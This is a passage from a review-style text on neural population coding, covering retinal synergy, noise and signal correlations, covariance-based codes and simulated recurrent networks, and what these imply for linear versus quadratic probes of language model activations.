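Synergy, where cells together convey more information than the sum of what they convey separately, can arise among neurons that have no noise correlations, so it does not by itself show that a code can be read only by a nonlinear probe. In *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code*, Schneidman, Puchalla and colleagues studied ganglion cells, which send the retina's output to the brain, in salamanders and guinea pigs that saw natural movies. A spike from one salamander cell conveyed 3.6 bits on average. Two cells that fired within 10 milliseconds of each other conveyed 5.3 bits, usually less than the sum of what the two spikes conveyed separately. But a spike from one cell combined with silence from three others conveyed on average 0.5 bits more than the sum of what the spike and the silences conveyed separately.

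Schneidman and colleagues explain this as a veto. Cell A fires at several kinds of event and cell B fires at only some of them, so when A fires and B stays silent, the events they share are ruled out. The effect appeared in cells with similar but not identical preferences. It was absent in cells of the same subtype, where B's silence removes A's events indiscriminately, and in cells that respond to opposite changes in light. The same results appeared in a model in which cells were correlated only because their preferences overlapped.

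A small example shows why a linear probe can still read such a pattern. Out of 16 equally likely images, neuron A fires only for images 1 and 2, and neuron B fires only for image 2. A's spike leaves two possible images, which gives 3 bits of information. B's silence rules out only image 2, which gives about 0.09 bits. Together they identify image 1, which provides 4 bits, so the synergy is about 0.9 bits. Yet the linear score A − B equals 1 for image 1 and 0 for all the others.

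The same holds for any population of neurons that fire independently once the stimulus is fixed. Let nᵢ be 1 if neuron i fires and 0 if it is silent, and let oᵢ(A) be the odds that it fires when the stimulus is A, meaning the probability of firing divided by the probability of silence. Because the probability of a word is the product of the probabilities for each neuron, taking the logarithm gives

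log [P(word | A) / P(word | B)] = constant + Σ nᵢ log [oᵢ(A) / oᵢ(B)].

The right-hand side is a linear probe. A neuron that fires in 20% of windows for leftward motion and 60% for rightward motion has odds of 0.25 and 1.5, so its spike adds ln 6, or about 1.8, to the evidence for rightward motion. With more than two stimuli, computing one linear score per stimulus and applying a softmax gives the exact probability of each. The main comparison by Osborne and colleagues assumes independent neurons, so linear probes on the full word could recover all the information that pooled counts lose in that comparison.

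An exception is a probe that has to identify the direction without knowing how long ago the motion began. Each direction then covers a mixture of times with different firing probabilities, and the best readout of a mixture isn't always linear. Time is a nuisance variable, like the polarity of the edge in the earlier example. The comparison doesn't measure how much information about direction a single linear probe would lose this way.

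Because recording neurons separately can't capture noise correlations, Osborne and colleagues also tested whether their result would hold with such correlations present. They added the same coupling between every pair of neurons while keeping each neuron's firing rate fixed. Positive correlations reduced the information in counts. The information in words fell slightly and then rose as the correlations grew stronger, so the advantage of words stayed about the same or increased. This held for correlations of 0.1 to 0.2, the usual range in experiments.

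The log probability of each word includes a coupling term, equal to J times the number of pairs that fire together. J is the same for every stimulus, so this term cancels when an observer compares two stimuli, and the best readout is still a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. Products of two neurons' activity matter only if the coupling changes with the stimulus.

### When noise correlations help or harm

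Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether noise correlations increase or decrease the information a population of neurons carries. Panzeri and colleagues conclude from modelling studies that correlations can do either or have no effect, depending on the readout and on how the correlations relate to the neurons' tuning. Le and Wei (2026) call the earlier findings somewhat confusing for the same reason.

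The case for harm begins with averaging. If N neurons have the same tuning, the same noise variance σ² and a noise correlation of c, their average has a noise variance of

σ² [c + (1 − c)/N].

With a correlation of c = 0.1 between neurons, averaging 100 of them reduces the variance to 0.109σ², about the same as averaging nine independent neurons. Adding more neurons never reduces it below 0.1σ². But if two neurons respond to the signal in opposite ways, a readout can subtract one response from the other. This adds their signals together and cancels the shared noise, so a positive correlation helps.

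Diverse tuning therefore lets a readout avoid much of the harm, but not when the noise matches the signal. Panzeri and colleagues describe *differential correlations*, in which random fluctuations shift the whole population's activity to what a slightly different stimulus would have produced. If these shifts are equivalent to changing the direction of motion by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the error of an unbiased estimate can't fall below 2 degrees, however many neurons it uses. A quadratic probe can't correct this either, because the fluctuation is indistinguishable from a real change in the stimulus.

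Under the *sign rule*, a common rule of thumb, noise correlations harm coding when they have the same sign as the *signal correlation*, the similarity of two neurons' average responses across stimuli. This is puzzling because nearby neurons often have positive correlations of both kinds. Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2025), in *Strong, but not Weak, Noise Correlations are Beneficial for Population Coding*, tested the rule on one type of ganglion cell in the rat retina. They showed the same retina three movies many times and calculated how much information pairs of neighbouring cells carried. They repeated the calculation after shuffling the trials, which removes noise correlations but leaves each cell's responses intact.

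The noise correlations were positive and similar for all three movies, but their effects differed. With drifting stripes, they helped pairs with a negative signal correlation and harmed pairs with a positive one, as the rule predicts. With a flickering checkerboard, they were generally harmful. With moving discs, the signal and noise correlations were both positive and about equally strong, yet the noise correlations helped, contrary to the rule.

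For weak correlations, Mahuas and colleagues derive that the gain in information is approximately proportional to

ρₙ (ρₙ − βρₛ),

where ρₙ is the noise correlation and ρₛ the signal correlation. The factor β is close to 1 for two equally unreliable neurons and approaches 0 as neurons become more reliable. With β = 1 and ρₛ = 0.3, a noise correlation of 0.1 reduces the information and one of 0.5 increases it. The reason is that a positive correlation adds noise to the sum of the two responses but removes noise from their difference. Once the correlation is strong enough, the cleaner difference more than compensates for the noisier sum. In a model of a large population, this improved the coding of fine visual detail at the expense of large features.

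Researchers also disagree partly because they measure information differently. *Fisher information* describes how well a population distinguishes a stimulus from its closest neighbours, while *mutual information* covers the whole range of stimuli. Mahuas and colleagues simulated two neurons with differential correlations. Stronger correlations always reduced the Fisher information, but sufficiently strong ones increased the mutual information.

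In these retinal recordings, the correlations shaped the noise but didn't indicate which movie was playing. When noise is Gaussian and its covariance doesn't change with the stimulus, a linear probe that corrects for the covariance is enough. A plain difference in means can still do badly, as it did when two units shared a disturbance.

### Signals in the covariance itself

One proposal for correlations as a separate channel, which Panzeri and colleagues cite, is that synchrony among visual neurons indicates whether they are responding to the same object or to separate ones. Shamir and Sompolinsky, in *Correlation Codes in Neuronal Populations*, calculated how much information this kind of code could hold. Their model neurons respond to an angle θ with bell-shaped noise, and the Fisher information has two parts:

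J = f′ᵀ C⁻¹ f′ + ½ Tr[(C⁻¹ C′)²].

Here f is the list of average responses, C is the covariance matrix, and a prime means the rate of change with the angle. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first part comes from the averages and the second from changes in the covariance.

When neurons with similar preferred angles have positively correlated noise, the information in their average responses levels off as the population grows. Shamir and Sompolinsky found that the information in how responses vary and covary keeps growing in proportion to the number of neurons. To isolate this second kind of information, they kept each neuron's average response the same at all angles. A weighted sum of responses is then inadequate, but if the population is large, a weighted sum of their products can distinguish two nearby angles about as well as any readout could.

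Almost all of this information was in the variances of single neurons. Changes in the covariances between different neurons added only a small amount, which levelled off in large populations. In this model, a stimulus can therefore change every correlation in the population while almost all the useful information is still in the variances.

If a readout squares each neuron's response and weights it by preferred angle, its accuracy on such a code also levels off in a large population, because noise shared across neurons remains after squaring. Shamir and Sompolinsky instead arrange the neurons by preferred angle, subtract the part of the activity that varies slowly from neuron to neuron, and then square the rest. The subtraction removes most of the shared noise and keeps each neuron's own variance. They suggest that real neurons could do this if their variances depend strongly enough on the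 stimulus.

Such tuning of variances is common in the nervous system, but the average is usually tuned too. Neurons that fire more also tend to vary more. In a Poisson process, the standard model of random spiking, the variance of the spike count equals its mean. A linear probe could then detect the difference in averages. Shamir and Sompolinsky argue that the variance still matters in this case, because shared noise can mask that difference. Their argument depends on noise correlations changing smoothly with preferred angle, which may not happen in real populations.

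### Codewords in the retina

The retina is well suited to studying stimulus-dependent correlations because researchers can record many of its output cells at once and repeat the same video hundreds of times. Ganmor, Segev and Schneidman (2015), in *A thesaurus for a neural population code*, showed salamander retinas two ten-second videos more than 600 times each. They divided each video into 500 moments of 20 milliseconds and represented the activity of 20 cells at each moment as a binary word.

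Twenty cells have more than a million possible words, far too many to measure how often each one occurs, even with 600 repeats. Ganmor and colleagues therefore fitted a model for each moment of the video, with one parameter for each cell and one for each pair of cells, 210 in total. They treated two words as similar in meaning if both made the same moments of the video likely.

Words with the same number of spikes often had very different meanings. The number of cells whose state differed between two words was also a poor predictor of how much their meanings differed, even when each cell had its own weight. When the researchers sorted the words into 120 clusters by meaning, many clusters had some cells that almost always fired or almost always stayed silent, while others varied nearly at random. The reliable cells differed from cluster to cluster. This rules out using a single set of weights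 to measure similarity across the whole code, but a linear probe with separate weights for each moment of the video could still adapt to different reliable cells.

Prentice, Marre and colleagues (2016), in *Error-Robust Modes of the Retinal Population Code*, described the activity of about 150 ganglion cells as a set of collective patterns. They found that these patterns represented different local features of the image than single cells did. This is a combinatorial code, but a weighted sum may be able to read it.

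Ganmor and colleagues come closer to the hard combinatorial code when they compare their model with one that has no noise correlations. On held-out repeats, the two models did about equally well at quiet moments. At many moments when the cells were active, the model with correlations gave the recorded words a likelihood orders of magnitude higher. In that model, the coupling between two cells can change from moment to moment, so the best readout may need the product of their activities.

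However, the comparison doesn't isolate the changes in coupling, because the rival model had no coupling. A model with fixed coupling might also have done much better than the one without coupling, and in that case the best readout would still be linear. Fixed coupling could also explain why correlations were strongest at active moments, since it has little effect while nearly all cells are silent. The average firing rate changes at active moments as well, so a mean-based readout would detect a change.

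Researchers can also compare linear and nonlinear decoders. *Nonlinear decoding of a complex movie from the mammalian retina* (Botella-Soler, Deny and colleagues, 2018) does this with recordings of 91 ganglion cells from a rat retina during a movie of randomly moving discs. The decoders reconstructed the brightness at 400 places in the image. The linear decoder had a separate weight for every cell at each of 61 time steps. Nonlinear decoders, including a neural network, were significantly more accurate on parts of the movie not used for training.

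Most of this improvement came from the timing of spikes within each cell's own spike train, not from co-activation between cells. The nonlinear decoders used this timing to better distinguish spikes caused by a passing disc from spikes that cells fired spontaneously under constant light. Noise correlations between cells made only a slight difference. A nonlinear probe can therefore beat a linear one by a wide margin even when little of the missing information is in the relations between units.

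### Correlations that change with a remembered location

The most direct search for signals that appear in correlations but not in averages used recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in short-term memory. *Condition-Dependent Noise Correlations without Condition-Dependent Spike Counts* (Kim, Panichello and Moore, 2026) used 25 recording sessions from three macaques. A square flashed at one of eight locations, and the monkey remembered the location for about a second and a half, then was rewarded for looking there. The recordings contain 8,225 units, an average of 329 per session, though some units may combine spikes from several neurons.

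Kim and colleagues analysed three periods: the response to the flash, the delay, and the last 125 milliseconds before the eye movement. For each period they trained a linear decoder to identify the location from the spike counts of all neurons in a session. They then removed neurons one at a time, starting with the largest weights, until accuracy fell to chance (12.5% for eight locations). They called the neurons removed up to that point selective and the rest non-selective. Between 44% and 57% of neurons were selective, depending on the period.

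To separate correlations from averages, the researchers took each neuron's counts at each location, subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. Every neuron then had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 at all eight locations, so neither carried information about the location. They then predicted one neuron's adjusted count from another's, which gives a slope equal to the pair's noise correlation. They classified a pair's correlation as dependent on location if a model with a separate slope for each location fitted significantly better than a model with one common slope, at p < 0.05.

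Such pairs occurred at broadly similar rates whether both neurons were selective, neither was, or only one was. In the period after the flash, the share that passed the test was highest for pairs of non-selective neurons. For all three types, the share was highest just before the eye movement. Pairs of nearby neurons were more likely to pass than distant pairs, so Kim and colleagues compared the types only for neurons less than a millimetre apart.

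At p < 0.05, about 5% of pairs should pass even if no correlation depends on location, so 5% is the baseline for each share. If 10% of pairs passed, false positives could account for almost half of them. Testing whether a share differs significantly from 5% is not very informative, because with this many pairs even a small difference would be significant. *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* (Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues, 2024), which first analysed these recordings, reports an average of 52,314 pairs per session, or about 1.3 million in total. With 100,000 independent pairs, a share of 5.3% would differ from 5% at p < 0.001. The pairs are also not independent, since each neuron belongs to hundreds of them.

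The true false-positive rate may also differ from 5%. The test assumes bell-shaped variation, but in a window of 125 milliseconds many neurons fire no spikes or only one. That window had the highest share of significant pairs even though its correlations were the weakest on average. Repeating the test after randomly shuffling the locations across trials would show how often it gives a positive result by chance. The decline with distance suggests that at least part of the effect is real, because there is no obvious reason for false positives alone to depend on how far apart two neurons are.

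"Non-selective" means that the remaining neurons together could not identify the location reliably. This is stricter than testing each neuron separately, but it does not prove that their averages are equal across locations. A neuron could also have the same total count for two locations but fire early in the window for one and late for the other, so its firing rate at each moment would differ.

Panichello and colleagues found that during the delay, the population alternated between "On" states, in which firing rates indicated the remembered location, and "Off" states, in which they barely did. This alternation could produce location-dependent correlations from an ordinary rate code. On states lasted 192 milliseconds on average and Off states 146 milliseconds, so some trials contain more On time than others. When the monkey is remembering the upper left, two neurons that both prefer that location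 will fire more on trials with more On time, which makes their spike counts positively correlated. An observer who knew the state at each moment would see only changes in firing rate. This explanation works less well for pairs of non-selective neurons. For these, Kim and colleagues suggest that inhibition may hide the location signal in a neuron's average, or that the inhibition itself depends on the location.

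Panichello and colleagues also found evidence that the remembered location affects which neurons fire together on a much shorter timescale. They looked for pairs in which one neuron tended to fire within 10 milliseconds of the other, which may indicate a connection between them. They counted the links that appeared for one location but not another, and compared this count with counts from data in which they had shuffled the locations. The links differed between locations by more than chance during Off states, when location explained only 0.7% of the variance in firing rates, compared with 8.2% during On states. This held when they compared only locations with matched firing rates. The shuffled comparison makes this result easier to interpret than the shares of significant pairs, but detecting the links requires combining many trials.

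On a single trial, the correlation between two neurons gives little information about the location. If the correlation is 0.1 for one location and −0.1 for another, the best rule is to guess the first location when both neurons deviate from their averages in the same direction, and the second otherwise. If their activity is normally distributed, this rule is right only 53% of the time. Correlations of 0.3 and −0.3 would raise that to 60%. A useful decoder would therefore have to combine many pairs, and its accuracy would depend on how much their information overlaps. Shamir and Sompolinsky's model gives some reason for caution, because the covariances between neurons added little and most of the signal came from the variances, which Kim and colleagues deliberately equalised.

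Kim and colleagues did not try to decode the location from the covariances of the whole population. A session with 329 neurons has 54,285 variances and covariances for each location. Panichello and colleagues show three example sessions with 59 to 80 trials at one location. With 70 trials, the standard error of a single weak correlation is about 0.12, which is as large as the average size of the correlations in these data. There are also fewer trials than neurons, which rules out ordinary quadratic discriminant analysis. According to Kim and colleagues, the number of trials such methods need grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons. They expect that implanted probes, which can record for longer, will eventually provide enough trials.

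## Simulated recurrent networks that signal by variance or pattern

Brain recordings rarely contain enough trials to measure how hundreds of neurons vary together. In a simulation, researchers can record every unit for as long as they like and change one factor at a time. Recurrent networks, in which units influence one another and eventually themselves, are especially useful because they generate many of their fluctuations internally.

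### A network with adapting thresholds

In the network of Girardi-Schappo, Maler and Longtin, weak inputs change the variance of the firing rate but leave its mean alone. The network has 100,000 excitatory neurons, each connected to all the others, and time advances in steps of one millisecond. Let X be 1 if a neuron fires in a given step and 0 if it doesn't, and let ρ be the fraction of all neurons that fire. Two equations update each neuron's voltage V and its firing threshold θ:

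V(t+1) = [I + μV(t) + Jρ(t)] × [1 − X(t)]

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − θ(t)/τ + uθ(t)X(t).

In the first equation, I is a constant input, μ is the fraction of the voltage that is kept from one step to the next, and J is the average strength of the connections. The second bracket resets the voltage to zero after a spike. Girardi-Schappo and colleagues set I to 1 and μ to 0. A neuron whose voltage V exceeds its threshold θ fires with probability 0.2 × (V − θ), up to a maximum of 1.

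In the second equation, the threshold loses a fraction 1/τ of its value at every step, so τ is the recovery time. Every spike raises the threshold by a fraction u, which is 0.1 in the simulations. The signal is a stream of external spikes that arrive randomly and independently at each neuron, at an average rate r.

In a network whose thresholds stay fixed at 1, a neuron that has not just fired has V − θ = Jρ, so it fires with probability 0.2Jρ. Activity shrinks by about a fifth at each step and dies out if J is 4, and grows by about a fifth at each step if J is 6. At J = 5, which physicists call the *critical point*, each spike causes one further spike on average, and activity can die out quickly or grow into a large avalanche.

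Adaptation keeps the average rate nearly constant when the input is weak. With a recovery time of 1,000 milliseconds, the 10% rise in threshold after a spike takes about 95 milliseconds to wear off. If a neuron fires more often than that, its threshold builds up and it slows down. If it fires less often, its threshold falls and it speeds up. Its long-run average therefore settles near 1/(uτ), or about 10 spikes per second, whatever the input. Doubling the recovery time roughly halves this average.

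The variance of ρ grows as the input weakens. The inputs are very weak, with r around one spike per neuron every 1,000 seconds, or about 100 external spikes per second across the network. Avalanches probably explain why the variance changes in this direction. External spikes arrive independently at each neuron, so a stronger input tends to spread activity out and break up these collective bursts.

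Stronger inputs raise the average rate, so the same network carries weak signals in the variance and strong ones in the rate. But in the main version of the model, the rate code is temporary, because when external spikes arrive faster than thresholds can recover, the thresholds grow exponentially until the network falls silent. Girardi-Schappo and colleagues measure the rate before this happens. Two other adaptation rules they tried give a stable rate code.

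The adaptive network codes weak inputs well over a range of connection strengths, while a network with constant thresholds does about as well only at the critical point. The best recovery times are between about 100 and 1,000 milliseconds, where both the entropy of ρ and the mutual information between ρ and the input are highest. Neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, recover over similar times.

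The entropy describes how varied ρ is while the input stays fixed, so a source of pure noise can also have high entropy. Girardi-Schappo and colleagues calculate mutual information by subtracting the average entropy of ρ with input from its entropy without input, whereas the usual definition starts from the entropy over all inputs combined. Their version would be zero if an input shifted the whole distribution of ρ without changing its shape, even though an observer could easily detect that input. It is therefore better suited to studying the variance code than to comparing the two codes.

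### A variance code made of tiny correlations

In the model, a pattern is just the fraction of neurons that are active. If 1,000 of the 100,000 neurons fire, there are more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible sets of 1,000 neurons, and the analysis counts them all as the same pattern. The simulation therefore demonstrates a variance code in a single number, but it does not show whether weak inputs produce distinctive combinations of active neurons like those measured in the retina and area MT.

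The code still depends on co-activation. A neuron that can only fire or stay silent has a variance fixed by its average, and weak inputs leave the averages unchanged. So when the variance of ρ changes, the covariances between neurons must have changed. For N neurons that each fire with probability p and have an average correlation of c,

variance of ρ = p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (N − 1)c].

With 100,000 neurons, an average correlation of only 0.00003 makes the variance four times as large as it would be for independent neurons. Such a correlation is too small to detect by testing pairs, but its effect adds up over five billion pairs.

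A probe on each neuron's average activity would therefore miss the weak inputs. A quadratic probe with a weight for every pair of neurons could detect them, but it would have billions of weights. A much simpler method is to sum the activity of all neurons at each moment and measure how much the sum varies over time. Pooling across neurons makes the signal detectable in this network, although it lost information in MT. Averaging the pooled rate over time as well would remove the signal again.

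The original network lacks the inhibitory neurons found in real cortical circuits. Girardi-Schappo, Maler and Longtin (2025) added weak inhibition in a follow-up, *Coding and information processing with firing threshold adaptation near criticality*, and the network still coded by variance, with the same range of favourable recovery times. Networks with constant thresholds needed stronger inputs to code by variance, as well as connections stronger than the critical value.

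This is a mild test, because the inhibition in the follow-up does not depend on the excitatory neurons' latest spikes. In many models of the cortex, inhibition rises and falls with excitation and so cancels much of the shared fluctuation, which carries the signal here. The follow-up does not test whether the code would survive that kind of inhibition.

### Barcodes that label memories

Another recurrent model does produce distinctive patterns of active units. It is based on recordings from black-capped chickadees, which hide seeds and later return for them. Many neurons in a chickadee's hippocampus fire at particular places, and neighbouring places produce similar activity. When the bird hides a seed, an additional sparse pattern, called a *barcode*, appears briefly, and it reappears when the bird retrieves that seed. Even neighbouring sites have unrelated barcodes, and their neurons overlap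 almost at random with those that signal place.

Fang, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus*, simulated 5,000 units for an animal on a circular track with 100 positions. Each unit has a voltage v, and its activity x equals v if v is positive and zero otherwise. The voltages change according to

dv/dt = −g(x)v + rJx + p,

where p is the input that signals the animal's place, J is a matrix of random connection weights, and g(x) is a leak that grows with the total activity and so keeps it in check. The factor r turns the recurrent connections on or off. When r is 0, the units simply reflect their place inputs. When r is 1, the random connections repeatedly mix the activity of all units, and the network becomes chaotic, so the small differences between the inputs from neighbouring positions grow into large differences in activity.

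The result depends on how widely the random weights vary. With a small spread, the place inputs dominate and there is no barcode. With a large spread, the activity at each position is unrelated to the activity at any other. With an intermediate spread, the pattern has both a place component, from the continuous place input, and a component specific to the position. Fang and colleagues chose an intermediate value because it produces activity that resembles the recordings. They also tried to produce barcodes without recurrence by passing the place inputs through a large hidden layer, but this needed an unreasonable number of neurons.

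The model stores a memory by strengthening the connections between units that are active together while the bird hides the seed. That pattern of activity then becomes an *attractor*, a state to which the network returns from similar starting points. The pattern also includes an input that signals the presence of a seed. When the bird comes back, the place input reproduces part of the pattern, and the recurrent connections restore the rest, including the barcode.

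Fang and colleagues tested what each component contributes by removing it. They stored three seeds, two of them fairly close together, and gave each version of the model two tasks.

| Model | Is there a seed here? | Where is the nearest seed? |
|---|---|---|
| Place and barcode | distinguishes nearby sites | usually finds it, if the seed input is strong enough |
| Place only | merges the two nearby seeds | often recalls the wrong seed |
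| Barcode only | correct | fails unless the bird is already at the site |

If the full model stores seeds at sites 1 and 3, its output correctly shows that site 2 is empty. The barcodes keep similar memories apart, and the place code provides a measure of distance, so a bird can recall a nearby seed over a distant one. A stronger seed input widens the search.

In the terms used earlier, barcodes are an easy combinatorial code, because they change the activity of individual units and a weighted sum can read them. Fang and colleagues use a weighted sum to detect whether a seed is present, and they set its weights in a way similar to a mean-activation probe. Each time the bird hides a seed, they add the current activity vector to the weights, so after several seeds the weights point in the direction of the average activity at storage. This readout works because the recurrent connections have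 already restored the stored pattern, which is the nonlinear step.

Some averages would still miss the barcodes. Total activity in the chaotic state stays roughly constant, so it doesn't identify the site. Averaging over many stored seeds blurs the barcodes, because they are unrelated and each contributes only a small share. A difference-in-means probe that compares hiding a seed with visiting a site would mostly find what the hiding events share, such as the seed input, and would miss the barcode that distinguishes one memory from another.

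### A network that maps covariances to covariances

The covariance perceptron receives its signal in the covariances of its inputs, whereas the adaptive network and the barcode model receive theirs as changes in average input. A classical perceptron compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. If the inputs vary over time, it can use each input's average, and the fluctuations are only noise. In *The covariance perceptron*, Gilson, Dahmen and colleagues (2020) train a network to use the fluctuations instead.

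The network is linear. If x(t) is the list of inputs at time t and y(t) the list of outputs, then

y(t) = Ay(t−1) + Wx(t),

where W contains the weights from inputs to outputs and A the recurrent weights between outputs. Without recurrence, an average input X produces an average output WX, and an input covariance matrix P produces the output covariance matrix

Q = WPWᵀ.

Each entry of the output covariance matrix Q is a sum of input covariances, each multiplied by a product of two weights.

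Computing the sum and the difference of two inputs turns a class difference in covariance into a class difference in variance, as in the earlier example of two units that agree or disagree. If the average inputs are the same in both classes, the average outputs are too, so the signal stays in the variance. Making a decision still requires a nonlinear step to measure which output fluctuates more.

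The recurrent weights let the network use the order of events. Suppose two inputs each have a variance of 1. In class A, input 2 partly repeats input 1 one step later, and in class B, input 1 partly repeats input 2 one step later. At any single moment the two inputs are uncorrelated in both classes. A connection from output 1 to output 2 delays the first signal by one step, so the second output becomes x₂(t) + x₁(t−1). If the delayed covariance is 0.5, this sum has a variance of 3 in class A and 2 in class B. Gilson and colleagues show that a network can learn such weights, and also apply the method to images of moving digits.

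Gilson and colleagues calculate the covariances in this model over time within a single trial, so the system can estimate them without seeing the same stimulus again. This makes them different from noise correlations. The closest counterpart in a language model is covariance across the tokens of one text.

### When covariances hold more than means

*Capacity of the covariance perceptron* (Dahmen, Gilson and Helias, 2019) calculates how many patterns such a network can classify. Each pattern is a random covariance matrix for m inputs, and for each pair of the n outputs, a random label sets whether their covariance must be positive or negative. All input variances equal 1, so only the covariances between different inputs carry information. The capacity is the largest number of patterns for which some choice of weights gets every label right.

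For large networks, and without a safety margin around the decision threshold, the capacity is 8m/(n − 1). For a classical perceptron that reads means, it is 2m for any number of outputs. With 100 inputs, the formulas give:

| Outputs | Labels per covariance pattern | Covariance patterns | Mean patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 800 | 200 |
| 3 | 3 | 400 | 200 |
| 5 | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 45 | 89 | 200 |

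The covariance perceptron thus classifies more patterns than the classical perceptron if it has fewer than five outputs, and fewer if it has more than five. With two outputs, it has four times the capacity of one classical perceptron with twice the weights, because it can adjust both sets of weights that enter the single covariance. With more outputs, the same weights have to produce several covariances, and these requirements conflict.

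Counting whole patterns exaggerates this decline, because a pattern counts only if all its labels are right, and the number of labels per pattern grows quickly with the number of outputs. Multiplying the number of patterns by the number of labels per pattern gives 4mn correct labels for covariances, compared with 2mn for means. Both networks have mn weights, so the covariance perceptron always stores twice as many labels per weight.

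Dahmen and colleagues also report a much larger advantage in *information capacity*, the number of bits that a conventional computer would need to store the same classifications as a table. With 100 inputs and two outputs, the covariance perceptron's table is almost 200 times as large, mostly because describing one input pattern takes 4,950 covariances but only 100 means. The larger table doesn't mean that the network can distinguish 200 times as many patterns.

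The best weights are much harder to find than those of a classical perceptron. In simulations with 100 inputs and two outputs, the best of three numerical methods worked for up to about 600 patterns, compared with 800 in theory. The learning rule that Gilson and colleagues derived, which is meant to be closer to biology, did only about as well as a classical perceptron. A network that has to learn its weights may therefore not gain the theoretical advantage.

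These results also apply to some quadratic probes. With two outputs, the covariance perceptron subtracts the means from two weighted sums, multiplies them, and averages the product over time. This is the low-compute quadratic probe that Lee and Kondor proposed, averaged over a sequence. Its large capacity lets it distinguish many patterns but also fit many random labels.

### Combining means, covariances and higher orders

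A covariance perceptron ignores the means, but a practical classifier should use whatever distinguishes the classes. Nestler, Helias and Gilson (2023), in *Neuronal architecture extracts statistical temporal patterns*, extend it to do this with a feedforward network. Each output first forms a weighted sum y of the inputs, then passes it through the function

z = α₁y + α₂(y − ȳ)² + α₃(y − ȳ)³,

where ȳ is the average of y over time. The average of z is then a weighted combination of the mean of y, its variance and its *third cumulant*, which measures whether large deviations tend to be upward or downward. For example, the sequences −1, −1, 2 and 1, 1, −2 both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, but their third cumulants are 2 and −2. Training adjusts the three coefficients as well as the weights, so it can discover which statistics matter.

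Nestler and colleagues first generated sequences whose classes differed in known statistics, and training usually picked out the right ones. When classes differed in two statistics, the network often relied on only one, and it tended to favor the lower-order one, preferring the mean to the covariance and the covariance to the third cumulant. Higher-order statistics are harder to estimate from a short sequence, and a penalty on coefficient size reinforced the competition between statistics. The networks that Fischer and colleagues trained on the two-unit task showed a similar preference for means.

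Nestler and colleagues then tested 18 sets of real recordings. On NATOPS, a collection of gestures used to direct aircraft, the full network reached 75% accuracy, compared with 53% using only the mean, 32% using only the covariance and 42% using only the third cumulant. However, they got the three single-statistic results by switching off the other coefficients after training. Because the shared weights had been trained for the combination, a network trained on means alone might well exceed 53%, so the 22-point gap between the full network and the mean-only result probably overstates what the higher-order statistics add.

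The best combination varied between datasets. It was mostly quadratic for epilepsy-related recordings and mostly linear for spoken Japanese vowels. A larger model with a separate weight for every covariance and third cumulant was usually more accurate than Nestler and colleagues' network, but usually less accurate when limited to the same number of trained weights. For a fixed number of weights, combining the inputs before applying the nonlinear function is therefore more efficient.

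Covariance can also represent how certain a network is. *Uncertainty Quantification in Working Memory via Moment Neural Networks* (2024) trains a recurrent network that tracks the means and covariances of its units' activity, which affect each other. Training adjusts the covariances to represent uncertainty about the task. A network with only means could instead represent uncertainty in the mean activity of additional units, so the result doesn't establish whether a network that could use either method would need covariance.

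### How much a variance can transmit

When a cortical neuron's excitatory and inhibitory inputs are balanced, more activity in the neurons that feed it increases the fluctuations in its input current without changing the average. *Information Coding in the Variance of Neural Activity* treats this as a communication channel with *multiplicative noise*, where the current is the signal times a random number rather than the signal plus a random number, as in the more familiar *additive noise*.

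Making the signals stronger makes them easier to tell apart when the noise is additive, but not when it is multiplicative. With additive noise of standard deviation 1, an observer who sees one sample can tell a signal of 1 from a signal of 2 with 69% accuracy. If both signals are ten times as strong, the observer makes almost no errors. With multiplicative noise, the best accuracy for spreads of 1 and 2 is the 66% from the earlier example, and it stays the same for spreads of 10 and 20 because the noise grows with the signal.

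The logarithm of the current's size is the logarithm of the signal plus the logarithm of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.1, so a single sample is typically off by a factor of about three, however strong the signal is. Sending more information requires a wider range of signals or more samples. Measuring a variance to within about 10% takes around 200 independent samples.

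These samples can come from many neurons at once or from one neuron over time. In the adaptive network, all neurons contribute to a single fluctuating number, so an observer has to collect samples over time, and samples from successive milliseconds are unlikely to be independent. This is a disadvantage for an animal that has to react quickly to a weak stimulus.

The same paper calculates bounds on the capacity of the variance channel and finds that additional noise can increase that capacity. *Synaptic unreliability facilitates information transmission in balanced cortical populations* (Gatys, Ecker and colleagues, 2015) studies one source of such noise. Synapses, the connections between neurons, often fail to transmit a spike. In a balanced circuit, this unreliability increases the information that the current carries about the signal, especially if the signal changes fast. Other systems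 that benefit from noise usually have an optimal amount, beyond which more noise is harmful, but Gatys and colleagues find no such limit here. A likely reason is that more incoming spikes cause more random failures, so the added noise grows with the signal and contributes to the variance that carries it.

### What a simulation can establish

The simulations show that raising the threshold after each spike is enough to produce a variance code, that random recurrent connections are enough to produce barcodes, and that a network can learn to classify its inputs by their covariances alone. Researchers can also show what each component does by removing it and running the network again, as Fang and colleagues did for place and barcode activity.

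However, the outcome depends on what the researchers build into the simulation. In *An uncertainty principle for neural coding*, Grgurich and Blair (2020) simulated 12 cells whose firing rates depend on the direction a rat's head faces, not on how fast it turns. They could still decode the speed from the order in which pairs of cells fired, because the head passes the cells' preferred directions in the reverse order when it turns the other way. But speed is the rate at which direction changes, so a decoder that followed the firing rates over time could also have calculated it. Grgurich and Blair generated the spikes from recorded head movements, which guaranteed that the spikes would carry information about speed.

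Different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. *Internally generated population activity in cortical networks hinders information transmission* (Huang, Pouget and Doiron, 2022) simulates spiking neurons whose excitatory and inhibitory connections depend on their positions. The activity this network generates internally interferes with the signal, whereas similar activity in the adaptive network carries it.

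A model's agreement with recordings is also weaker evidence when researchers have adjusted the model to produce it. Fang and colleagues chose the spread of their random weights and the level of spiking noise so that the correlations would resemble those in chickadees. The ablations are more informative, because the place-only and barcode-only models fail in opposite ways without having been tuned to do so.

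These simulations don't show how common such codes are in networks trained for other purposes. The covariance perceptron learns to use covariances because the means in its task contain no useful information. When Nestler and colleagues left a network free to use the mean or other statistics, it tended to use the mean, and text may provide informative means for most properties that researchers want to probe in language models.

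## Measurements of what averaging over tokens loses

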